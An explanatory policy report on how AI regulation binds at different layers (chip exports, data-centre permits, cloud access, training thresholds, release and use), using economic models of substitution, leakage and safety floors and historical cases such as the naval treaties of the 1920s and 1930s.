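# How binding limits on AI development shift between layers of regulation

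## The layers of AI regulation and what makes a limit bind

Since 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies then rented time on these chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts these rentals too.

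A government that wants to limit AI development has to choose a layer, meaning a point at which a rule can apply. The people it restricts may respond by doing the same thing at another layer, and the government may then extend its limit to that layer. The table lists seven layers, roughly in order from raw material to finished product. TPP is the US government's measure of chip speed, FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, and MW is electric power in megawatts.

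| Layer | What a rule limits | Who answers for it | A rule in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and sale | Speed and memory of chips, and who may buy them | Chip designers, foundries, exporters | US rule of January 2026: case-by-case review of exports to China for chips below 21,000 TPP, presumed denial for faster ones |
| Data centre siting and power | Size and location of sites | The company that applies for the permit | New York order of July 2026: a pause on state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more |
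| Cloud access | Computing that a customer may rent | Chip exporters, data centre owners and operators | US rule of November 2026: a licence requirement where a foreign data centre gives Chinese and certain other companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Training run | Size of the run, or duties that start at a given size | Model developers | California's SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP |
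| Registration | Offering a model that the state has no record of | Providers of the service | China's filing requirement for public generative-AI services |
| Release | Conditions for putting a model on the market | Model developers | EU AI Act: documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| Use | Purposes and methods | Companies that deploy a system, sometimes end users | EU AI Act: ban on systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities |

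The number of responsible parties grows from the chip layer down to the people who use AI. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 percent, while one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading foundries use. A regulator of the chip layer therefore has few companies to watch. Cloud providers are also few, and they already meter customers' usage for billing and can cut a customer off at once. The companies that deploy AI and the people who use it are far more numerous, but they know what the system is for, whereas an export official inspecting a shipment of chips cannot tell whether they will run a climate model or a weapons programme. One company can also be responsible at several layers.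 Google, for example, rents out computing, develops models and sells applications.

A registry on its own only keeps a record, but registration can also control release. In China, a public-facing service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it launches. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). At the training layer, by contrast, SB 53 sets no limit on the size of a training run but imposes duties above a compute threshold.

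### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A training threshold in FLOP counts all the operations in a run, regardless of how long it took. Chip rules use a rate instead. To calculate a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, an exporter takes its peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second (in trillions), doubles it, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers. The doubling counts each step's multiplication and addition separately, as WikiChip also does. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a figure that already includes the doubling, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

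The cloud rule adds up TPP across chips. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would cross the 12,000,000 threshold. Running continuously at full 16-bit speed, those 758 H100s would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company that rents just under the cloud limit is therefore far below the scale of training run that California's law covers, though both rules are nominally about large-scale computing.

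Megawatts measure the electricity a site can draw, including for cooling. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, New York's 50 MW would power about 35,000 of them, and the cloud rule's 758 chips would draw about one megawatt. Utilities can usefully meter this power, but the measurement doesn't show how efficient the chips are or whether they run AI at all.

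Units also age. In 2006 US officials dropped an earlier measure of computer speed because, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records, it put machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors on a par with special-order supercomputers. TPP has a blind spot of its own: the H100 and its successor the H200 have the same score, although the H200 moves data from memory faster. The January 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has a second ceiling for this, on memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. (The Bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department's export-control office.)

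Many governments define general-purpose AI without a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies seventeen jurisdictions that define the term. Fifteen of them use a verbal description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and Korea add a quantitative trigger.

### Layers and levels

A rule's layer is where it attaches, and its level is who makes it and in what form: a treaty, a national statute, an agency rule, a letter to one company, a state law, a local ordinance or a private contract. In the New York data centre dispute, rules at several levels attach to the same layer. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 told the state's environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete applications for sites of 50 MW or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First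 Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that towns can still issue their own permits. The legislature had already passed a bill in June with a lower threshold of 20 MW, which Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) sets beside the order. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that the stricter bill had still not reached the governor in early December.

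Private companies also make rules. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Nvidia's requirement limits cloud access, the same layer as the Commerce Department's rule, but does so through a supplier's terms.

At the narrowest public level, a government gives orders to a single company. On 12 June 2026, BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser; Tech Policy Press, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). The Commerce Department later reversed the decision. No statute or general rule changed in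 those weeks, but for a time the directive affected who could use a frontier model more than most legislation has.

The distinction also helps explain American policy, which its makers describe as deregulation. In *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, an essay for The Guardian, Alanoca and Lévesque (2025) pointed out that countries regulate different parts of the AI "stack", the hardware, data centres and software behind a product such as ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act began with visible applications in health, employment and policing. China restricts models to combat deepfakes. The US leaves chatbots and image generators largely alone but controls exports of advanced chips and, under President Biden, also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Alanoca and Lévesque summed up the American pattern as "light touch at the surface, iron grip at the core".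 A country can regulate applications lightly and chips heavily, so looking at a single layer can give a misleading picture of its policy. Nelson (2026) similarly argues in *The mirage of AI deregulation* that President Trump's drive to override state AI laws is itself a strong intervention, however it is worded.

Alanoca and Lévesque go further, arguing that regulation is moving from applications to building blocks, but this is less convincing. They compare the EU's early rules with later American and Chinese ones, so the difference may reflect which government was acting rather than a change over time. The light touch on applications in the US is also limited to the federal government. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the Institute for Law & AI's count, on subjects that include applications such as deepfakes and biased decision systems.

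### Binding and slack

A limit binds when relaxing it slightly would change what a person or company does. It is slack when something else stops them first, so a rule can be in force without affecting what they do.

A rule might require developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. This threshold has no effect on a firm that can afford only 10^24 FLOP. Doubling or halving it would not change the model the firm trains, because its budget is the limit. The threshold does bind a firm that could pay for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but trims its run to just under 10^26 to avoid reporting. A firm that trains at 10^27 FLOP and files its report is harder to classify, because reporting takes some effort but a slightly higher threshold would not change its plans. Economists measure the strength of a limit by its shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of whatever the limit restricts and is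 zero when the limit does not bind.

In New York, the governor's order pauses permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for one year, while the legislature's bill would apply from 20 MW. A developer planning a 30 MW site would therefore have to wait under the bill but not under the order. Even for an 80 MW site, the order may not bind. Nearly 12 gigawatts of large-load requests were waiting for connection to the state's grid in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). If a project would have waited longer for power than for its permit, the pause would delay it little or not at all.

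Whether a limit binds depends on whom it applies to and what other constraints they face, so the text of the rule alone isn't enough to tell. The best test is to relax the limit and see whether behavior changes. The United States came close to running that test in January 2026, when it moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for export to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying them, in order to steer demand toward Chinese chips. For a lab that complied, the American limit on those chips no longer bound, because the lab was already following its own government's guidance not to buy them.

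### What it means for a constraint to move

People who say that a constraint on AI "has moved" may be describing any of three events, each of which requires different evidence.

Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to a layer, place or method that the rule does not cover. Showing it requires evidence that, soon after the rule took effect, the people it restricted did less of the activity where the rule applied and more where it did not. Chip imports partly fit this pattern. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review. But import totals do not separate chips rented to Chinese customers from those smuggled on to China or used by local firms. Rental records by customer would be much better evidence.

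In rule extension, the regulator extends its rules to the layer where the activity went. The evidence for this is a new legal text and a stated reason that points to the workaround. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing anyone from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. However, BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered the renting, which would make part of the new rule a clarification rather than an extension. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that a company selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations.

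A bottleneck shift is a change in which input is scarcest, and it can happen without a change in the law. It shows up in prices and waiting times, for example when chips become easier to get while the wait for electricity grows. DLA Piper reports that more than 8 of the roughly 12 gigawatts in New York's queue for grid connections arrived in 2025, which suggests that power may be becoming the scarce input there. This is weak evidence, since a company can request a connection for a site it never builds, and chip prices and delivery times for the same period are needed for comparison.

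A bottleneck shift can be hard to distinguish from displacement. If data centres multiply in Malaysia after the United States tightens its chip controls, Chinese demand may have moved there to escape the controls, or developers of every nationality may have gone there because land and power were easier to find. The customers would differ in each case. If the controls are the cause, Chinese companies should account for an unusually large share of the new capacity, and they should have arrived after the controls were tightened. If power is the cause, American and European firms, which the controls never restricted, should be building there at about the same rate as Chinese firms.

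## Why a limit at one layer moves pressure to another

An AI developer can spend money on training a model or on inference, the computing a finished model uses when it runs. More training produces a better model, and more inference lets the same model work on a problem for longer. If a government caps training, the developer still has the money it would have spent above the cap, and inference is an obvious way to spend it. The cap's effect depends on how well inference can substitute for training.

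### One firm with two inputs

Suppose that a firm's capability C depends on its training T and its inference I in this way:

C = T^0.6 × I^0.4

The firm has a budget of 100, and a unit of either input costs 1. The numbers are invented, but the formula has two plausible properties: extra units of one input help less and less, and the firm can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other.

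Without rules, the firm does best with 60 units of training and 40 of inference, for a capability of about 51. One more unit of either would add about 0.51 to capability, so the firm gains nothing by moving money between them.

Now suppose a regulator caps training at 30. The firm moves the freed money into inference, which rises to 70, and capability falls by about 17 percent, to about 42. If inference had stayed at 40, capability would have fallen by about 34 percent. A regulator who assumed that inference wouldn't change would therefore expect the cap to reduce capability by twice as much as it does.

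Suppose the regulator then caps inference at 40. The firm chose that amount when neither input was capped, so this cap alone would not have affected it. Added to the training cap, the inference cap lowers capability from 42 to 34 and leaves the firm with 30 units of money it cannot spend on either input.

The shadow price of the training cap measures this pressure. It is the slope dV/da, where V(a) is the best capability the firm can reach under a cap of a. At a cap of 30, one more unit of training would add 0.84 to capability, but the firm would have to take the money from inference, which would lower capability by 0.24. The shadow price is the difference, 0.60.

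The same reasoning extends to any number of limits. With a budget of B, a training cap of a and an inference cap of b, the firm maximises C subject to:

- T + I ≤ B, with shadow price λ
- T ≤ a, with shadow price μ
- I ≤ b, with shadow price ν

No shadow price is negative, and at the firm's best choice:

λ(B − T − I) = 0, μ(a − T) = 0, ν(b − I) = 0

Each line multiplies a limit's shadow price by the room left under it and sets the product to zero. At least one of the two must therefore be zero, so a limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. Economists call this complementary slackness.

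| Limits in force | Training | Inference | Capability | λ (budget) | μ (training cap) | ν (inference cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget only | 60 | 40 | 51 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Budget, inference cap of 40 | 60 | 40 | 51 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| Budget, training cap of 30 | 30 | 70 | 42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | – |
| Budget and both caps | 30 | 40 | 34 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The inference cap is the same in the second and last rows, but its shadow price rises from zero to 0.34 because the training cap makes the firm want more inference. The budget's shadow price falls, and by the last row money no longer limits the firm. The firm would then willingly pay for anything else that raises capability, such as more efficient algorithms, or for a way around one of the caps.

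### When shifting does not help

The result changes if the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Chips and electricity are roughly like this inside a data centre, since chips cannot run without power and extra power does not make up for missing chips. Suppose that training and inference also had to come in a ratio of 60 to 40, and that any excess of one was useless. A training cap of 30 would then halve capability. The firm would cut inference to 20 as well, leaving half its budget unused. A further cap on inference at 40 would have no effect.

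At the other extreme, inference might replace training unit for unit. The training cap would then not reduce the firm's capability until a second rule blocked inference. The next table gives capability in each case, scaled so that the firm's unrestricted choice always yields 51.

| How the inputs combine | No caps | Training cap of 30 | Training cap of 30, inference cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 51 | 51 | 36 |
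| Partial substitutes (T^0.6 × I^0.4) | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| Fixed proportions | 51 | 26 | 26 |

Displacement therefore depends on how easily other inputs can replace the one being limited. A rule on an easily replaced input achieves little by itself, but no second rule is needed if the input has no substitute. Where real AI systems fall between these extremes is an empirical question, covered in the section on training-compute thresholds.

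Developers can substitute one location for another, just as they can substitute inputs. An H100 chip in a Malaysian data centre does the same arithmetic as one in Shenzhen. For a Chinese lab that cannot buy the chip, renting it abroad is therefore a close substitute, though an imperfect one because the owner can raise the rent or cut the lab off.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate puts a number on displacement:

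leakage rate = increase in activity outside the rule's reach ÷ reduction the rule caused within it

If a rule removes 100,000 chips' worth of computing from one country, and the affected companies rent 40,000 chips' worth abroad that they would not otherwise have rented, the leakage rate is 40 percent and the net reduction is 60,000. At 100 percent, the activity has moved but the total is unchanged. Above 100 percent, the rule has increased the total. The rate can also be negative. In the fixed-proportions example, training falls by 30 and inference falls with it by 20, so the rate is minus 67 percent.

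Both halves of the fraction compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule, and nobody observes the second of these directly.

Measured leakage depends just as much on the choice of unit. In the partial-substitutes example, the firm moves 30 units of spending from training to inference, so leakage is 100 percent in money. But the firm recovers only about half of the capability it would have lost. The cap still reduces the firm's capability by 17 percent, so it would be wrong to call it a total failure based on spending alone.

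Apart from substitutability, leakage depends mainly on the cost of moving, the chance of detection, the penalty and the regulator's speed. Suppose moving is worth 10 to a firm and costs it 4. If the move is illegal, with a fine of 50 and a 10 percent chance that the regulator notices, the expected fine is 5 and the firm still gains 1 by moving. At a 15 percent chance, the expected fine is 7.5 and the firm does not move. A lawful workaround carries no fine, so detection matters only because a regulator has to know about a gap before it can close it.

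A fast regulator discourages moves even before it acts. A move that costs 4 up front and brings in 2 a year is profitable only if the gap stays open for more than two years, so a firm that expects a new rule to close the gap next year won't move. Measured leakage rates, which a later section gives for finance, climate and crime policy, reflect all of these influences.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

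The two-input example ends after one move by the firm, but real regulators respond. The economist Edward Kane called the resulting exchange a "regulatory dialectic". A regulator makes a rule, firms find a way round it, the regulator writes a new rule to block the workaround, and the firms adapt again. Kane (1981) used the idea in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* to explain how American banks changed in the 1960s and 1970s.

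*Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* (Kane, 1984) gives a condition under which companies will avoid a regulation. A law might forbid one company to sell two financial products, such as bank accounts and insurance. Producing them together is cheaper than producing them separately, because they can share computers and branches. A company can get round the law, perhaps through a subsidiary, at some cost. It will do so if producing the products together and avoiding the law costs less in total than producing them separately.

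In Kane's numerical example, a rule requires separate production, which costs 10. Joint production costs 8, but avoiding the rule costs another 3, so firms comply. Better technology then cuts the cost of joint production to 7 and of avoidance to 2. The total is now 9, so firms avoid the rule even though its wording hasn't changed. Kane assumes that the regulator spends 3 on administration throughout. At first, society loses that 3 plus the 2 that joint production would have saved. Afterwards, firms spend 2 on avoidance instead, so the total loss is still 5 even though the rule no longer keeps production separate.

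In deposit insurance, for example, the federal government covered up to $100,000 for each combination of account holders at each institution. Brokers wrote software that split fortunes of several million dollars into $100,000 pieces and spread them across many banks, so the ceiling no longer limited anyone who used a broker. Banks could also change regulators by switching between state and federal charters or between types of institution. Kane counted as many as 120 possible regulatory settings. In this report's terms, a bank could move to another level of rule as well as another layer.

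Kane expected regulators to lose ground in this exchange. Agency heads usually have short time horizons and answer to politicians, while a firm's managers profit directly from finding a gap. The 1981 paper's central hypothesis is that when technology and markets change quickly, firms respond sooner and regulators later, until innovation overwhelms the rules.

Regulators may also fail to close a gap because they disagree about it. Kane's later chapter, *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, gives an example from the American ceilings on deposit interest. Between 1970 and 1973, regulators lifted the ceiling on large certificates of deposit to help big banks compete. Money market funds could then pool small savers' money and put it in these certificates, where the ceiling on small deposits did not apply. Banking regulators might have liked to stop the funds, but the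 Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw them and fought the banking agencies' attempts to obtain the legal power to do so. Kane argues that agencies try to protect their territory, and that an agency gains budget and standing when the firms it oversees win business from firms that another agency oversees.

In Kane's dialectic, a rule holds for as long as avoiding it costs more than it gains, so the sequence does not imply that rules always fail. The speed difference is also an assumption about average behaviour, which Kane applied to a period of high inflation and rapid computerisation. In AI policy, about four years passed between the first American chip controls and the rule on rented computing, but the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic took effect almost at once. An agency that can write to a single company may move much faster than one that has to draft a general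 rule.

Kane also rejected the view that competition between regulators is merely a "competition in laxity". A bad regulator loses territory and budget when firms leave it, which gives it a reason to drop wasteful rules and learn from its rivals. The argument is strong for laws that mainly protected banks from competition, but weaker for safety rules, because a firm that moves to a laxer regulator may save money while people with no say in the move bear the added risk.

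### Goodhart's boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, came to a similar conclusion from the financial crisis. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that regulation with any real effect makes business less profitable for the firms it covers, so customers and money flow to firms just outside the rules. This flow grows stronger as a rule becomes more effective.

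*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier et al., 2009), which Goodhart co-wrote, gives the fullest version of the argument in an appendix. One of its examples is "narrow banking", an old proposal to guarantee deposits only at banks that hold very safe assets and to let all other banks fail. Safe assets earn little, so narrow banks can't offer depositors much interest. In normal times, the other banks would therefore grow faster and end up providing most of the credit and many of the payments. The boundary between the two groups would make a crisis worse, because panicked depositors would rush back to the guaranteed banks and the others would have to sell assets at any price.

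Regulated firms also move their own activities outside the regulated sector. Before 2007, banks set up separate companies to hold assets that would have required more capital on their own books. When the market fell, many banks felt unable to let these companies fail, so they took the risk back. Supervisors were surprised, though Brunnermeier and colleagues thought they should have expected it.

Banning the business outside the boundary tends to fail, according to the report. A bank on the restricted side can route its payments through an affiliate on the permitted side, and foreign firms can offer the same service. Once enough voters have money in the unregulated sector, they will demand protection for it too. Brunnermeier and colleagues considered regulating every financial firm incompatible with a market economy, and regulating none politically unacceptable. Even with no regulation, a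 boundary would remain between cash and bank deposits, and people would run from deposits to cash in a crisis.

According to the report, regulation can be worthwhile even if business always moves out of its reach, depending on what the regulator wants. A supervisor trying to keep the main banks from failing can be content for risky lending to go elsewhere. British regulators, for example, were relieved that foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the large London office development. But this reasoning holds only if the harm moves with the business. If a government restricts a dangerous AI capability and a company develops it abroad, the capability may still endanger the country that restricted it.

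British banking in the 1970s is an example of rule extension. Much property lending had moved to "fringe banks" outside the main controls, and when the property market collapsed in 1973, these banks collapsed too. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones. The government had found that it could not let them fail, so it extended regulation to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979, about six years after the crisis.

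Goodhart's group advised, above all, drawing a regulatory boundary where customers have few substitutes on the other side, as in the fixed-proportions case. They also suggested rules that bind only when most needed, such as during a credit boom, so that firms have less reason to build permanent ways around them. Size thresholds need particular care because firms gather just below them. In finance, the group partly welcomed this, since a fund that stays small to escape supervision is also easier to let fail. An AI developer that trims a training run to just under a reporting threshold does not become less dangerous in the same way, unless the threshold happens to mark a real change in risk.

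A government can also make the substitute less attractive without banning it. If it limits how much a household may borrow against a home, borrowers could get around the limit by taking out a second mortgage or borrowing from a bank abroad. Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed that courts should enforce a home loan only if it was a first mortgage from a bank established in the country. Anyone could still lend outside the limit, but a lender who did so could not recover the money in court.

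The report adds that if regulated firms are not looking for ways round a rule, the rule may be having no effect. This is a useful warning sign, but a very effective rule can produce the same behaviour by leaving firms no way round it. Outside observers may be unable to tell the two cases apart until someone relaxes the rule.

### A safety rule that makes products less safe

Kane and Goodhart wrote about how firms respond to limits on themselves. AI products usually pass through several firms, and a rule on one can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and an application firm adapts it for a particular market, for example to summarise doctors' notes.

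The game runs in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or "floor", for the developer's model, the finished product or both.
2. The developer invests in safety and performance, or walks away.
3. The application firm sees the result and adds to it, or walks away.
4. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

The simplest version, which Laufer and colleagues set out in the first draft of the paper, leaves performance aside. Let b be the safety level the developer reaches and s the level of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in 1 of revenue, and each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds. If the two firms share revenue equally:

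developer's profit = s/2 − b²

application firm's profit = s/2 − (s − b)²

Without regulation, the application firm adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives from the developer, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer invests 0.25 for the same reason. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the application firm alone. The product already exceeds this floor, but the rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Before the rule, the application firm would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped there, leaving the developer with a share of a worse product. Under the rule, the application firm has to reach 0.49 or leave the market. Doing all the work itself costs it about 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays. The developer then collects 0.245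 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore cuts its investment to zero, and final safety falls to 0.49.

A drop of 0.01 is small, but the product's safety falls at any floor between 0.375 and 0.50, and by almost a quarter near the bottom of that range. Floors outside that range give very different results. The table applies the paper's equations to several floors, again with revenue shared equally.

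| Developer's floor | Application firm's floor | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
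| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The floor can backfire even though the product was already above it, because it changes what the application firm would do if the developer cut back. With a single firm, complementary slackness would rule this out, because a floor below what the firm already does has a shadow price of zero and changes nothing. A regulator who checks only whether today's products meet a proposed standard would miss this interaction between the firms.

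In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the situation to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on suppliers. Suppliers may relax their own checks because they know restaurants have to inspect the food anyway.

A floor on the developer alone does not backfire, because the application firm still adds its usual amount afterwards. A high floor on the application firm alone also raises safety, to 1.00 in the table, but the developer does less than a third of the work and takes all the profit. Adding a floor of 0.50 for the developer keeps safety at 1.00, and both firms earn more than they would with no regulation. The firms could not have reached this result by agreement, without a rule to make both their promises credible. Once the developer had invested its 0.50, the application firm would do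 better to add 0.25 than the 0.50 it had promised, and the developer, foreseeing this, would not invest so much in the first place.

Regulating both layers isn't enough if the floors are too low. With floors of 0.10 and 0.45, the developer still cuts its investment and final safety falls.

The effect does not depend on the equal split. When the firms in Laufer and colleagues' example bargain over revenue after learning of the 0.49 floor, and choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the developer takes about 88 percent and invests 0.245. Final safety is again 0.49. In the revised paper, firms can also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this quadratic form, some weak floor on the application firm backfires whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The condition covers cases where safety work makes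 performance cheaper and, up to a limit, cases where it makes performance more expensive.

These results are all theoretical. The paper contains no data on actual firms, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law. The model also makes strong assumptions. It treats safety as a single number that everyone can observe, assumes that firms always comply if they stay in the market, and includes only one developer and one application firm, with no competitors. It also assumes that the application firm can only add safety, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards in practice.

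The most important assumption may be that customers pay for safety. A safety floor can backfire only if it is below the level firms would have reached without regulation. If customers paid nothing for safety, that level would be zero, and no floor could be below it. Backfiring is therefore a greater concern for defects that buyers notice, such as errors in medical summaries, than for risks that fall mostly on outsiders, such as help with a cyberattack. Even for defects that buyers notice, a regulator would need to know what firms would do without the rule to tell whether a floor was weak.

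The game also has only one round, so it leaves out later effects. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a weak rule might make stronger ones politically acceptable or use up the political will to regulate. Either effect could outweigh the initial change in safety, and so could the later rounds of rule and avoidance that Kane described.

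## Earlier limits on weapons, encryption and supercomputers

Kane's cycle of rule, avoidance and new rule is easier to follow in cases that are over. In the twentieth century, governments limited battleships, nuclear missile launchers, and exports of encryption and computers. Each limit had to be set in some unit, and anything that unit didn't measure became a possible way to avoid the limit.

### Battleships and cruisers

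At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, five naval powers agreed to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. They measured tonnage by standard displacement, the weight of a fully equipped ship without its fuel. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. For other warships except aircraft carriers, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build.

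The negotiators knew about this gap. Fanning (1994) traces it in *Peace and Disarmament* to a quarrel over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to hunt them. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for a limit on the size of each ship.

Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and guarded trade routes. Before the treaty they normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons. Afterwards the leading navies built "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen under construction and Japan had eight building or projected, according to Braisted (*On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, 1991). The United States had started only two, but by February 1929 its programme had grown to 23. France and Japan also built cruisers and submarines to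 make up for their smaller battleship allowances, according to the publisher's summary of *Warships After London* (Pen & Sword).

The treaty caused only part of this. Britain's Hawkins class, a wartime design, already displaced 9,750 tons, and in 1920 American planners had proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. But the limit did bind. Some American blueprints from 1920 were for 12,000-ton ships, and fitting 8-inch guns, long range and high speed into 10,000 tons left little weight for armour. In 1930 an American naval constructor, Captain A. H. Van Keuren, called the result "an artificial type".

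Leakage in the United States was very roughly 27 to 44 percent, measured as extra cruiser tonnage divided by the cut in planned capital-ship tonnage. The General Board, the US Navy's panel of senior officers, had wanted between 820,000 and 1,000,000 tons of capital ships, and the treaty cut that by about 295,000 to 475,000 tons. The 23 heavy cruisers came to about 230,000 tons, which was 130,000 more than the navy had planned before the treaty. Hughes doubted that the public would have paid for so many battleships, so the true rate may well have been higher.

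Britain, Japan and the United States tried to agree on limits for cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The Americans wanted large cruisers for the long distances of the Pacific, while the British wanted seventy or more, mostly smaller, for their trade routes. In 1929 negotiators looked for a "yardstick" to convert ships of different ages and gun sizes into one unit. Admiral Hilary Jones valued a 6-inch gun at nearly as much as an 8-inch gun (0.96), because its crew could load it by hand and fire faster. The General Board objected that such values were subjective. The London Treaty of April 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, instead divided cruisers by gun calibre and capped each group.

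| Tons allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

After eight years the limits were extended to the cruisers, and designers again turned to what the rules still allowed. Japan gave its Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed on light cruisers, and replaced them with 8-inch guns once the treaty had lapsed. The United States responded with the Brooklyn class, which also had fifteen guns. The treaty exempted most surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan put heavy armament on torpedo boats of about that size. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm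 in 1934.

The battleship limit nevertheless held for about fourteen years. The London Treaty extended the pause in building and required the three largest navies to dispose of nine more capital ships. Braisted thinks it helped the US Navy mainly by making Japan stop or sharply reduce construction, which let the Americans catch up in cruisers. Japan then refused to extend the treaties, and a new naval race followed, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* recounts.

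Some of the effort that the Washington Treaty diverted from battleships proved more useful than the battleships would have been. The treaty let navies turn unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and the US Navy's history of the treaty suggests that this encouraged them to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. Two American battlecruisers became the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which fought in the Pacific in the Second World War.

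### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze their long-range ballistic missile launchers for five years. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021) reproduces the text with an official commentary. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction, and neither could start building more. The United States could increase its submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by replacing older launchers.

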